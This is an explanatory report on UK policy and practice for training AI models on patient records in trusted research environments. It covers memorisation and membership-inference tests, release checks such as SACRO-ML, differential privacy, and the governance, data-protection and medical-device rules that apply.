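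These scores do not separate memorisation from medical knowledge. The model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might have. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old who had gone to hospital with a history of falls. The researchers treated this as a warning sign because the record contained so little else, though falls can also lead a doctor to suspect alcohol abuse.

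Tonekaboni and colleagues tried changing a patient's age to see whether the model's predicted diagnosis changed. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may be relying on one person's record. In the two cases they illustrate, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model is relying on a general pattern. They also tried membership inference on 10,000 records, using long stretches of each patient's history, and found no significant difference between training patients and others. That result is an average, so it could hide a few exposed patients.

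*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same hospital dataset but compares training patients with held-out patients throughout. A model that has learned only medicine should do equally well on both groups. The team trained a model with 49.5 million weights on 228,508 patients and ran three tests.

In the first, they gave the model up to 400 events or other tokens from a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. It did better with more history, but the gain was almost the same for both groups. Even with the longest histories, it scored only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher on training patients.

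The second test checked whether the model would reveal a diagnosis of depression. The researchers prompted it with the shortest opening section of each patient's record that no other training patient shared, making sure the section did not mention depression. They generated 20 continuations for each of 300 training patients and 300 other patients, all diagnosed with depression. In the version of the model that predicted best, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others. An opening that singled out a patient's record was therefore not enough to recover the diagnosis. However, these openings were deliberately short, and the diagnosis may have come later in the record than the model's continuation reached.

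For the third test, the researchers trained another copy of the model after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge could not help the model predict the label, so any success on training patients had to come from memorisation. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. The model had memorised some information, but very little about most patients, and it strongly favoured the correct label for only a few.

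The researchers also overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, and it recovered their labels almost perfectly. This shows that the test can detect strong memorisation, which makes the weak result for the larger model more convincing.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to national models. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of American models trained on the records of 118 million patients, the largest with a billion weights. The model that Stibbe and colleagues tested had about 217 weights for each training patient, while the largest Comet model has about 8 and Foresight about 4. A national model therefore has much less capacity to memorise everyone, but it could still memorise a few unusual patients. Stibbe and colleagues say researchers still need to test how memorisation changes with model size,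 the amount of data and training length.

### Tests on a model trained on doctors' notes

Notes are riskier than codes because they contain names, distinctive phrases and details that codes omit. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an openly available language model with about 9 billion weights on 378,035 notes from American family doctors. The notes covered 26,948 patients and still identified them. The researchers then varied what an attacker might know and measured how well the model's generated notes revealed six sensitive diagnoses.

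| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC | HIV (AUROC) | Abortion (AUROC) | Average advantage for training patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts, such as age, gender and occupation | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| The same facts, the name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the latest visit | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

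The last column compares training patients with similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. An acquaintance who knew only public facts would learn almost nothing from the model, but someone who had seen an appointment reminder could learn a great deal. Given the details in the last row, the model copied at least one passage from the patient's own notes in about 96% of the notes it generated, and those notes drew on nearly three different visits on average.

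Much of the copied text was harmless. About 36% was standard wording, such as headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. A test that only counted copied words would therefore exaggerate the leak. But doctors often paste sensitive details from one note into the next, and this repetition probably makes the model more likely to memorise them.

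The figures for diagnoses also need some caution. The researchers calculated them only from generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which was about a third of the notes for HIV. Nearly half of the patients in the HIV test had the virus, compared with 0.9% of the training patients, so a prediction of HIV could be less reliable in an ordinary group of patients. The researchers also chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and showed the model each note three times.

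NHS researchers would normally work with pseudonymised records, without the names and dates of birth that made this attack so effective. Ronaghi and colleagues accept that their results may overstate the risk for such data, but warn that de-identification does not remove every identifying detail from notes. A hospital planning to train a model on notes would need to repeat the test on its own de-identified text.

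### How realistic the attacks are

Many of these attacks assume that the attacker already has much of the patient's record, and so may have little left to learn. A criminal who wants medical data also has easier ways to get it. The UK Biobank sellers, for example, offered participants' records without needing to attack a model. GRAIMATTER calls a determined attacker unlikely in practice and uses one as a worst case. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* adds that research has described the theoretical risks well but offers little evidence of how much they matter in working TREs.

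The objection is strongest for models trained on coded records. Tonekaboni, Stibbe and their colleagues gave their simulated attackers long stretches of patients' histories and still found little sign of memorisation. It is weaker for models trained on notes, since a relative or a receptionist could easily know when someone last saw a doctor. It also does not fully apply to Knolle and colleagues' results from emergency department data, where some patients remained exposed to an attacker who knew only basic details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

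Attacks are also becoming easier. A newer method of membership inference needs only one or two comparison models, whereas an older one needed more than 100. Knolle and colleagues tried the newer method on two openly available chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison and no access to the training data. The attack could run on an ordinary computer and achieved AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. These scores are not directly comparable with those from standard tests, because the patients in the training data came from different hospitals than the patients outside it.

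A TRE that releases a model has to consider attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it cannot recall every copy if someone later finds a better method. SACRO-ML therefore includes a test that aims to set an upper limit on the risk by giving the simulated attacker more information than a real one is likely to have, including which records were in the training data. A model that passes is more likely to withstand future attacks, but one that fails may still be safe against any attack that someone could carry out.

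Staff would still have to decide how high a score is acceptable, and there is no agreed limit. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* attributes part of the disagreement to professional habits. Computer scientists tend to ask how often an attack would be right, while TRE staff want to prevent anyone from even believing they have identified a patient. Computer scientists might consider an attack weak if it is right 9% of the time, but TRE staff would also worry about the 99 people it wrongly linked to a disease.

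## Deciding whether and how a trained model may leave

There is no agreed limit for attack scores, so TRE staff have to weigh the test results against what the model is for and who will hold it. By the end of a project they have few ways to fix a bad choice of model type, so a team that discovers in its last month that its type stores patient records may have to start again.

### What to agree before training

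Before training, the stroke team should tell the operator what type of model it plans to build, whether it wants to take the model out, and who would use it. HIC, the Dundee safe haven, may ask for these details on a triage form, according to its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. If the plans change, HIC may have to reassess the project's approvals, which can add to its cost.

A trusted research environment may ban the export of trained models altogether. UK LLC lets researchers bring AI models in, but under a policy last modified in December 2025 it lets none out "under any circumstances", whatever the model's type or purpose. UK Biobank is more open, and expects researchers to describe a model's parameters, such as its weights, when they publish (*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*).

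Ethics committees also need to know about later uses. In an example from DARE UK, a health board commissions a researcher to build a model for sorting patients in A&E. The board will expect to use the model in its own hospitals and may want to share it with other boards. A committee that has approved only the research has not considered either step.

The team must also hold back some patients' records from training. Attack tests compare patients in the training data with patients outside it, so staff have no comparison group if the team trains on everyone. The split should be by patient, because someone with several hospital visits could otherwise appear on both sides. In its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, HIC also asks researchers to keep a description of the training data and well-documented code, which help staff spot risks sooner.

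### What GRAIMATTER recommended

In September 2022, Jefferson, Liley and colleagues published draft recommendations in the *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* and expected them to evolve. Reel, Cole and Jefferson summarise the main ones. Applications for approval should describe the risks of the model and how the team will control them. Researchers should train models with software that limits risky settings, and TRE staff should attack the finished model before releasing it. If a model is not safe to release, staff should consider other controls. Researchers, staff and approval committees need new training.

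Those other controls include keeping the model on a server and letting people send it queries. GRAIMATTER calls this "query control", and contrasts it with "identity control", in which staff check that the model is anonymous before releasing it. GRAIMATTER did not tell TREs which to choose, because the tests still needed expert interpretation. Two TREs could therefore follow the recommendations and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

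Expert checking is also expensive, because a TRE needs someone with substantial machine learning experience, either on its staff or under contract. However, *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* points out that requests to release a model are likely to be fairly rare. A statistician may produce many models while exploring the data, but an AI team usually wants to take out only the final version, so staff should have time to examine it closely. During the review, they can also check that the planned use still matches what the committee approved.

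### How SACRO-ML works

The SACRO-ML software implements several of these recommendations. Before training starts, TRE staff enter their limits in a settings file that researchers cannot change. Researchers then use SafeModel, which provides modified versions of common model types and warns them if they choose a risky setting.

A decision tree shows why this is useful. It sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether their blood pressure is above 150, until each patient reaches a final group called a leaf. By default, common software allows a leaf to contain only one patient, in which case the tree's prediction for that leaf is what happened to that patient. Staff can set a higher minimum, perhaps 20 patients, and SafeModel will warn a researcher who goes below it.

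During training, SafeModel uses differentially private methods where they are available. It also detects whether a researcher has changed a setting afterwards without retraining the model. Otherwise, someone could raise the recorded minimum leaf size and submit a decision tree that still had leaves containing only one record.

The next step is to run simulated membership and attribute inference attacks on the trained model. The attacks can work from a file of saved predictions, so staff can test models that researchers wrote in other programming languages. When the researcher asks to release the model, the software produces a report for the output checker, who makes the decision.

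SafeModel reduces the chance that a model will fail the attacks, but does not guarantee that it will pass. The version that Smith and colleagues describe covers decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees), support vector machines and neural networks built with one popular library. Its attacks suit models that make a prediction for each patient. Staff would also need tests designed for models that generate whole medical histories. A January 2026 version, *SACRO-ML* (2026), added new measures to one of the attacks.

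Eastern England SDE (2026) has built a release procedure around the SACRO-ML package. Researchers document the model's purpose and training, and checkers use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, return it for revision or refuse its release. The procedure followed a 14-month trial that received £393,725. According to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*, the trial "safely trained and exported outputs from AI and machine learning models". It is unclear from this wording whether any model's weights left the environment.

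### RELEASE-AI, from design to release

The RELEASE-AI framework covers the whole project in six phases. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out its 28 practical statements. It assigns each one to a role, such as researcher or TRE operator, and ranks it as something that person must, should or could do. The table shows what the phases might involve for the stroke team.

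| Phase | Example for the stroke model |
|---|---|
| Design | Choose a model that does not store records, and decide who will use it |
| Governance | Get approval for the intended use and the method of release |
| Development | Document the code and avoid settings that encourage memorisation |
| Evaluation | Measure accuracy on held-back patients and look for overfitting |
| Disclosure control | Attack the model and review the results |
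| Release | Publish it, license it or put it behind a query service |

The framework sorts projects into tiers according to how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. An openly published model from an HIV clinic would need stricter checks than a stroke model that one hospital uses internally. This helps staff focus on the riskiest projects, but someone still has to estimate how likely an attack is.

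A companion poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by what they produce rather than by algorithm, so staff who meet an unfamiliar model only have to decide which group it belongs to. If the model stores training records, the team can anonymise the training data and remove stored records where possible, or the TRE can restrict access to controlled queries by trusted users. For other groups, staff have to estimate the risk by simulating attacks.

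### How Swansea and Dundee assess a model

A Swansea University team that includes staff from SAIL, the Welsh databank, developed a procedure for the Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal, a TRE for dementia research. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025) report in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* that the portal now uses it. The table compares the Swansea proposals with HIC's procedure.

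| | Swansea (DPUK) | Dundee (HIC) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Researchers submit an AI risk assessment; the public, a clinician and an AI expert advise the data owner | Researchers may have to complete a triage form |
| Before release | Researchers and staff complete a second assessment | Staff review the triage form, training data, contracts and ethics |
| Technical test | Staff run simulated attacks | An expert with full access to the model attacks it and considers the worst case |
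| How staff judge the risk | A points score, from low to high | A report with numerical results, which staff interpret |
| Usual preference | Keep the model inside if possible | Decide case by case, with a right to refuse |

Swansea's score, the AI Risk Index, adds up points for the type of model, the data, the privacy protections, the method of release and any successful attacks. In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues give the example of a decision tree trained on genetic data, questionnaires and brain scans. The researcher has used synthetic data for protection and wants to move the model to a university server. A membership inference attack succeeds, but the model's total of 306 points still makes it medium risk.

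The index is quick to use and makes reviewers consider the same factors each time. But its points are based on how members of the public, researchers and data providers ranked the risks at workshops, so a score of 306 is not the probability of a leak. Because the points are added together, a low score for one factor can also offset a successful attack, which staff should investigate whatever the total. HIC's approach avoids this problem but depends more on the expert who interprets the report.

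The data providers at the Swansea workshops ranked attack tests as the most important evidence for a release decision, and agreements and licences as the least important. Most also felt unable to judge an AI project themselves, so they may rely heavily on whoever runs the tests.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Simulated attacks test a model only against known methods. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one patient's record can affect the trained model.

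Let D be a dataset that includes a particular patient, and D′ the same dataset without that patient. M is the training procedure, which involves some randomness, so it could produce many different models. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]**

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more or less likely any result can become because the patient's record was included. If ε is 0.1, no result becomes more than about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times, and if ε is 10, it is about 22,000 times, which gives very little protection. Many methods for neural networks also add a small term, δ, to the right-hand side, which allows slightly more leakage than ε alone.

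Differential privacy also limits membership inference, including by attacks not yet developed. An attack's true positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ if there is one. With an ε of 1, no δ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can correctly flag more than about 0.27% of training patients.

To train a neural network this way, the software limits how far each patient can shift the weights at each step, then adds random noise. The developers must choose what the guarantee protects, which *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the "protected unit". If the unit is one hospital visit and ε is 1, the limit for a patient with ten visits is e^10, or about 22,000 times, instead of about 2.7. Staff should therefore ask for a per-patient guarantee.

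Noise makes a model less accurate. Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues trained ordinary and differentially private versions of three models. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. They also ran membership inference attacks; a lower attack score means better protection.

| Model | F1 score, ordinary | F1 score, private | Attack score, ordinary | Attack score, private |
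|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.735 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The support vector machine became much safer but lost about a third of its F1 score. The random forest lost accuracy and gained almost no protection from the attack. These results come from one small experiment, so another team could see a very different trade-off.

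Differential privacy is likely to reduce accuracy most for rare conditions. Suppose a hospital publishes patient counts using a standard differentially private method with an ε of 0.5, which typically changes each count by about three. This makes no practical difference to a count of 10,000 stroke patients, but a count of four patients with a rare disorder could easily become one or seven. Adding noise during training causes the same problem, because noise that hides one patient can also hide the few others with the same disease. This may barely affect a model's overall accuracy, so a team should measure the loss of accuracy separately for each rare condition that matters to the project.

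Differential privacy also does not stop a model from revealing what its developers trained it to predict. If a model learns from thousands of patient records that a certain blood result suggests HIV, it can still make that inference about someone whose record was not in the training data.

### Ways to use a model

Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* (2024) lists three reasons for exporting a model: to publish it, to train it further on other data, and to use it in care. The paper argues that none of these necessarily requires the model to leave the research environment.

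| Choice | Protection that remains | Use that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Only what the team built into the model | Little, unless the team reduced accuracy to protect privacy |
| Release under contract | The same, plus the recipient's legal promises | Others need an agreement to check or reuse the model |
| Queries to a model kept inside | The weights stay inside, and the operator can limit and log queries | Users cannot inspect or adapt the model, and depend on the service |
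| Export of findings only | Staff check each finding | The model cannot give predictions for new patients outside |
| Federated learning | Each environment keeps its own records | Every site needs compatible data, software and computing power |

Open release is best for science because anyone can test the model. DPUK would instead keep published models in a library inside the TRE, where other researchers could apply to use them. Those researchers could then repeat a study, but people without access could not check its claims.

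A contract can forbid the recipient from attacking the model or passing it on. Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues warn that such terms are hard to enforce across borders. UK Biobank's data appeared on a Chinese marketplace despite its contracts. A contract is more useful when the recipient is another secure environment, which can control who opens the model file.

Query services prevent an attacker from examining the weights. The operator can also block suspicious activity, such as many nearly identical queries. But a clinic screening all its patients would also send many queries, so a strict limit could stop useful work. GRAIMATTER recommends that an outside party test any limits. Query services offer less protection for a model that generates text, since the model trained on American doctors' notes revealed sensitive details in response to prompts alone.

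The clinic also has to send patients' details to the service. Homomorphic encryption would let the server calculate a prediction without being able to read those details. Researchers at the Swansea workshops ranked it among the hardest protections to put into practice.

In federated learning, the model travels between environments and the patient records stay where they are. Each environment trains a copy on its own patients and sends the changes in the weights to a coordinator, which combines them and sends back an updated model. The process then repeats. Zhang and Kamel Boulos describe a related system in mainland Europe, the "personal health train", which sends researchers' questions to data stations.

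Federated learning keeps the records in place, but changes in the model's weights can still reveal information about patients. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* calls it "orchestration, not a guarantee". Secure aggregation can hide each site's changes from the coordinator, who sees only the total, but the final model may still have memorised information about patients. Data providers at the Swansea workshops had less confidence in federated learning than in any other protection they ranked.

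TREs also need to decide when to check a model that moves between them. GRAIMATTER suggests that full identity checks may be able to wait until the model leaves the network. HIC is stricter and treats even a transfer between two projects in its own TRE as an export followed by an import. Applying that rule to every update would make federated learning impractical, since training can take hundreds of rounds. A workable compromise would be to approve the whole network in advance, encrypt the updates and test the final model before anyone takes it out.

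### When a model is personal data

A model may itself be personal data. If so, anyone who receives it needs a lawful basis for using it, as they would for patient records. Reel and colleagues warn that this could apply to models trained in TREs.

In its guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO distinguishes between models that contain personal data by design and those that contain it by accident. A nearest-neighbour model trained on patient records is in the first group because it stores those records. A neural network is in the second if someone can use it to infer information about identifiable patients in its training data.

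The legal question is whether anyone could identify a patient by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. The answer can depend on who holds the model, because a hospital with its patients' original records could recognise details that a stranger would not. Before an open release, the team has to consider everyone who might download the model, including people who know a patient well.

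Smith and colleagues say that the ICO recognises the risk of attacks but offers general advice instead of practical tools for testing models. The ICO's *AI and data protection risk toolkit* is a spreadsheet that helps organisations reduce the risks of their AI systems, but it cannot test a model by attacking it. The reasoning in the ICO's August 2026 draft on TREs implies that training a model in a TRE does not by itself make the model anonymous.

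Checkers have little established practice to follow. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which examines the equivalent European Union guidelines, notes that checking trained models is recent and that a standard handbook for output checkers does not cover machine learning. Until the ICO gives clearer advice, a team should treat a complex model as personal data unless its tests give good reason not to. It is often easy to justify concluding that a simple model is not personal data.

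### Should only knowledge leave?

medConfidential argues that large models should stay inside, and that only the knowledge researchers gain from them should leave. It says researchers can do the abstract testing needed for clinical safety in the TRE, then export findings that others can understand and challenge. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which found that the steroid dexamethasone helped some patients with COVID-19. Doctors could act on that result without seeing anyone's records.

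Developers can reply that doctors cannot use a model to treat patients if it has to stay inside the research environment. A doctor can remember a finding about one drug but cannot reproduce a calculation that combines hundreds of past events. If the model's benefit comes from that calculation, publishing only a summary of the findings would lose most of the benefit.

The case made by the campaign group medConfidential is strongest for research that aims to discover a treatment or a risk factor, and weaker for prediction. The group suggests that researchers who don't understand their results use principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to a few combinations that capture most of the variation in the data. This would not solve the problem for prediction, because the method can reveal broad patterns but may not explain why a model gave one patient a high risk. medConfidential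 also says that nobody can check whether large models contain patient data. Memorisation tests can partly check this, but they cannot rule it out.

A query service would let doctors use the model without receiving it. But a prediction for a named patient is not an aggregate result, so a platform with rules like OpenSAFELY's would need new permission to send one out. The operator would also have to keep the service running whenever clinics needed it, and medical device rules could apply. A research environment with a three-day queue for output checks is far from able to run such a service.

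### Decision one: a regression with 12 variables

Suppose the stroke team trains a logistic regression on the records of 400,000 patients, of whom 9,000 had a stroke within five years. The model has a constant and one weight for each of 12 variables, including age, blood pressure and smoking. The team wants to publish all 13 numbers.

With about 30,000 patients for each number in the model, overfitting is unlikely. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* explains that regression weights are normally safe because adding a patient changes all of them, so nobody can find that patient's values by simple subtraction. Felix Ritchie, one of its authors, once argued for withholding at least one weight from every regression but later decided this was unnecessary. An exception would be a regression equivalent to a table of averages, which is likely only with one or two yes-or-no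 variables.

Staff should still check how many patients each variable describes. If only three patients had a particular clotting disorder and all three had strokes, the weight for that disorder would describe those three people. The team could remove the variable or combine it with similar disorders.

A saved model file can also contain the training data. The statistics program R, for example, normally stores that data inside a saved regression, so exporting the file could release all 400,000 records. The team should instead copy the 13 numbers into a text file, and staff should check that it contains nothing else.

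If the approvals allow publication, the TRE should release this model openly. Doctors could then use it as a calculator, and other researchers could test it on their own patients. A contract or a query service would make both uses harder and add almost no protection. At UK LLC, the team would first have to ask whether the ban on exporting AI models covers a regression, which is both an ordinary statistical result and a basic form of machine learning.

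### Decision two: a model that generates patient histories

Suppose a team trains a model with 100 million weights on the coded hospital histories of 2 million patients. Given part of a history, the model generates possible future events, including diagnoses of HIV, depression and rare diseases. The team wants to publish the weights so that hospitals can adapt the model.

Staff run the membership attack on 10,000 training patients and 10,000 patients held back from training. On average, it does little better than guessing, but at its strictest setting it flags 30 of the training patients and only one of the others. If the sample is representative, about 6,000 of the 2 million patients are similarly exposed. Staff also give the model the start of some patients' histories. It generates the correct rare diagnosis more often for training patients than for similar patients outside the training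 data.

The TRE should refuse open release. Most patients appear to be safe, but those who are exposed may have the conditions they would most want to keep private, and nobody could withdraw the weights if a better attack appeared. Releasing the model only to hospitals under contract would reduce the number of copies, but each copy would still contain the same information.

The team could retrain the model with differential privacy for each patient, then repeat the tests. If the new version no longer predicted rare diseases well, one of the main reasons for building such a large model would be gone. Staff would also need to check whether a researcher had hidden records in the weights. They could do this by rerunning the team's code and comparing the results, though this would be expensive for a model of this size.

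For now, the model should stay inside the TRE. The team can export checked tables of the model's accuracy and any findings about which events predict disease. The team could also use those findings to build a small regression for one condition and submit that for release. If another hospital wants to test the large model, the TRE could bring in that hospital's records, or send the model to another secure environment under contract, with both operators' approval.

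A query service could come later, if the team obtains permission for clinical use. It should return one approved risk estimate, such as the chance of a stroke within five years, and never a generated patient history. This would give a doctor the number needed for the consultation and reveal far less to an attacker than a list of predicted diagnoses would.

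## Assigning responsibility across environments and after release

Suppose the TRE releases the stroke regression and a software company builds it into GPs' software as a risk calculator. Two years later, a practice notices that the calculator shows very high risks for several healthy patients. The cause could be a bad diabetes label in the training data, an error in the university's code or a mistake in the company's software. The practice needs to know whom to contact, and that person needs the authority to stop the calculator.

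### Who answers for what

| Body | What it answers for | In the stroke project |
|---|---|---|
| Data controller | Whether and why anyone may use the records, and what patients are told | NHS England, for its copy of the GP records |
| Environment's operator | Security, logs and output checks | The staff who run the TRE |
| Research institution | Its researchers' conduct, the quality of the study and keeping to the approved purpose | The university |
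| Funder | What it pays for and the conditions it attaches | A charity or research council |
| Company that deploys the model | The product's safety and any patient data the company handles | The GP software company |

An operator usually acts as a processor, which data protection law defines as an organisation that handles data on a controller's instructions. It has its own security duties but cannot choose a new purpose for the records. Outside advisers are more important for NHS England's national SDE because NHS England is both controller and operator, so no separate operator can question its instructions.

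The university is usually also the study's sponsor, the organisation with overall responsibility for the research. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) confirms that sponsors keep oversight even when a study involves only access to data. A sponsoring university therefore cannot leave all supervision to the TRE.

A funder could become a data controller by deciding how researchers use the records, but not just by paying for the study. A funder that is not a controller can still require, as a condition of its grant, a public register entry, preserved code or a plan for maintaining the model.

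Responsibility is less clear when several bodies share these roles, as they did for Foresight. The stroke team's agreement should name who approves new uses, who keeps the training data, who receives reports of errors and who can withdraw the model.

### Which standards apply to an environment

*How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) reports that about 100 secure environments hold health data in the UK. No mandatory standards apply to all of them, so each institution chooses its own basic protections. Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation, which the 2024 Sudlow Review of UK health data also recommended. Jefferson directs DARE UK, the research programme behind one of the candidate standards, but UK Biobank's lack of an airlock supports their case for accreditation.

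That standard is *SATRE*, the Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments. An environment must meet all 75 of its mandatory statements to call itself compliant, and there are also recommended and optional statements. Organisations assess themselves. The Health Informatics Centre, University of Dundee (2026), which runs the Dundee safe haven, published an assessment with a score and supporting evidence for each statement. Outsiders can question both, but a self-assessment is weaker than an inspection.

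| Scheme | What it covers | Main limit for AI on patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Act accreditation | Environments holding government data, assessed by the UK Statistics Authority | It is for non-health data |
| Scottish accreditation | Scotland's safe havens | It does not apply elsewhere |
| SATRE | How operators build and run a TRE | It is voluntary |
| Government guidance of July 2026 | Government-funded holders of human genomic data | It does not cover environments that hold only other health records |
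| Our Future Health's accreditation | Outside environments that want to use its data | It protects only that programme's data |

The government may add more requirements. In April 2026, after the UK Biobank listings, the UK government (2026) told Parliament that it would soon issue guidance "on control of data from research studies". The Department of Health and Social Care published narrower guidance in July. It sets out how holders of genomic data should decide on access, which security requirements apply and what to consider when applicants are abroad.

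None of these schemes gives the UK a common, binding test for releasing AI models. UK LLC refuses every release, while Dundee decides case by case. NHS policy makes SDEs the main route to patient data, yet Eastern England SDE had to develop its own release procedure. A hospital that receives a model from an accredited environment should therefore ask for the results of the attack tests as well as the certificate.

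### How ready the English network is

NHS England reviewed all 12 environments in its network in summer 2025, before the new Health Data Research Service (HDRS) took over funding them. It found that the technical platforms worked, but that automation and the tools for finding data were still developing. Most environments had good relationships with local organisations and involved patients well. Governance worked but was still changing, and some environments were much more mature than others.

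The network has also simplified applications. All 12 environments now share one application form and one method of calculating costs. But each region still has its own approval process, so regions may reach different decisions on the same application.

Researchers are using the network, which had hosted 559 projects by December 2025, but that total does not show how many projects finished or how many trained AI models. The programme only partly met its five objectives, though NHS England says it made substantial progress despite delays and uncertain funding. The evaluators consider it too early to judge the benefits in detail, because the original plan was for a ten-year programme.

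The review examined seven areas, including technology, governance and public involvement. Model release was not one of them, although reviewers may have considered it under governance. An environment found ready for research may therefore lack staff who can assess a neural network.

### What the Health Data Research Service has promised

HDRS is a UK-wide company owned by the government and is separate from HDR UK, the research institute involved in Foresight. According to the OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026), it will build on the SDE network and give researchers a "single front door" for access to linked data. The government is providing £500 million and Wellcome is providing £100 million.

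The Health Data Research Service (HDRS) launched in July 2026, according to BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026), but the full service was not necessarily ready. In June, when the company had nine staff, its chair, Nicola Blackwood, said of the access point, "We have not built it yet", in evidence published in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026). NHS England had promised the first services by the end of 2026, with others to follow, in *Health Data Research Service*.

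The £600 million is for five years, and HDRS is meant to support itself by about 2030. Its chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that about half of the first year's money would maintain existing services, including the SDEs. HDRS plans to start with GP, hospital, prescribing and death records, which Ivarsson expects will be enough to answer most researchers' questions. She hopes to cut researchers' waits for data from months or years to weeks.

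HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (6 December 2026) announces £7.2 million for 11 projects. One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider health records, and another will compare children's care across 14 hospitals. HDRS is also running 43 technology projects across the four nations, which will test ways of connecting data that other researchers could reuse.

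Ivarsson said that "at the moment" developers may train AI models on health data only inside TREs that have an airlock, audit all activity and review outputs before release. This position rules out sending patient records to an AI company's own servers, but it does not settle whether a trained model counts as an output or which tests it would have to pass. HDRS may fund one project on how to audit AI training and another on automating output checks.

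In June, HDRS had not decided who would be the data controller for the records it makes available. Several witnesses to the committee had proposed that HDRS take over this role for GP data from about 6,000 practices. This would give researchers one organisation to deal with, but GPs could lose much of their remaining influence over research. Ivarsson said HDRS had a mandate to recommend changes across the system. She suggested that removing a duplicate approval might mean persuading the body responsible for it, so HDRS may not be able to impose common rules.

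### What the Health Bill would change

The Health Bill would create a single patient record for each person in England, combining information that GPs, hospitals and other services now hold separately. A hospital doctor treating a stroke patient could then see recent blood pressure readings from the GP without asking for them.

Nesta says the record is mainly for patients' care and that full access is not expected until 2028, so it would not automatically give researchers a new database. Research could benefit indirectly if the record requires different computer systems to describe a diagnosis or test in the same way. The stroke team would then spend less time reconciling records, although a shared format would not correct a wrong diagnosis.

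The UK government's *Data and technology enabling working group report*, written for the 10 Year Health Plan, recommends a legal framework that would let staff use the patient record for research and planning as well as care. Patients might reasonably expect a hospital doctor to see their GP record, but not a company to train a model on it. Ministers should therefore settle the research purpose and the opt-out before anyone connects the records.

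The bill would also abolish NHS England, and whoever takes over the pandemic GP data and the national SDE would need to keep NHS England's promises to GPs and patients as well as run its computer systems. For example, someone must remain responsible for Foresight, a paused model that is still inside the SDE.

MPs were due to finish their work on the bill on 7 and 8 September 2026, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) for those debates. By late October the bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords, where peers examine a bill in detail, and the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) for peers called for further scrutiny and amendment. The bill had not become law by 1 December, when the PoliticsHome opinion article *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) argued that it should include patient rights and open technical standards.

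### When a model becomes a medical device

UK law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing a disease or predicting a patient's risk. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the rules.

The stroke team is reporting research when it publishes its 13 numbers in a journal, but a company that sells a calculator based on those numbers to guide treatment becomes the manufacturer of a medical device. The company must show that the calculator is safe and works as claimed, even though it never saw the training records. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that the lowest-risk devices meet the rules, but an independent body must check all others.

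A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients has generally fallen outside the rules for selling medical devices. It still has to manage the risk to patients, and so does any NHS organisation that installs a company's model. The TRE's tests do not show that a model is safe to use in care, because a model can reveal nothing about the patients whose records it was trained on and still give dangerous advice.

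The manufacturer must also monitor the calculator in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Suppose the model gives 10,000 patients an average five-year stroke risk of 5%, so it predicts that about 500 will have a stroke. If only 350 do, the model may be out of date because treatment has improved, or doctors may have acted on its warnings and prevented many of the other 150. The company would need to know who received treatment before deciding whether to change the model.

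The company would also have to wait five years for the full result. Checking for strokes after one year would give an earlier warning, but it would need hospital and death records that it does not normally hold. HDRS hopes to support this kind of monitoring for devices and medicines, so the environment used to train a model could later help test it.

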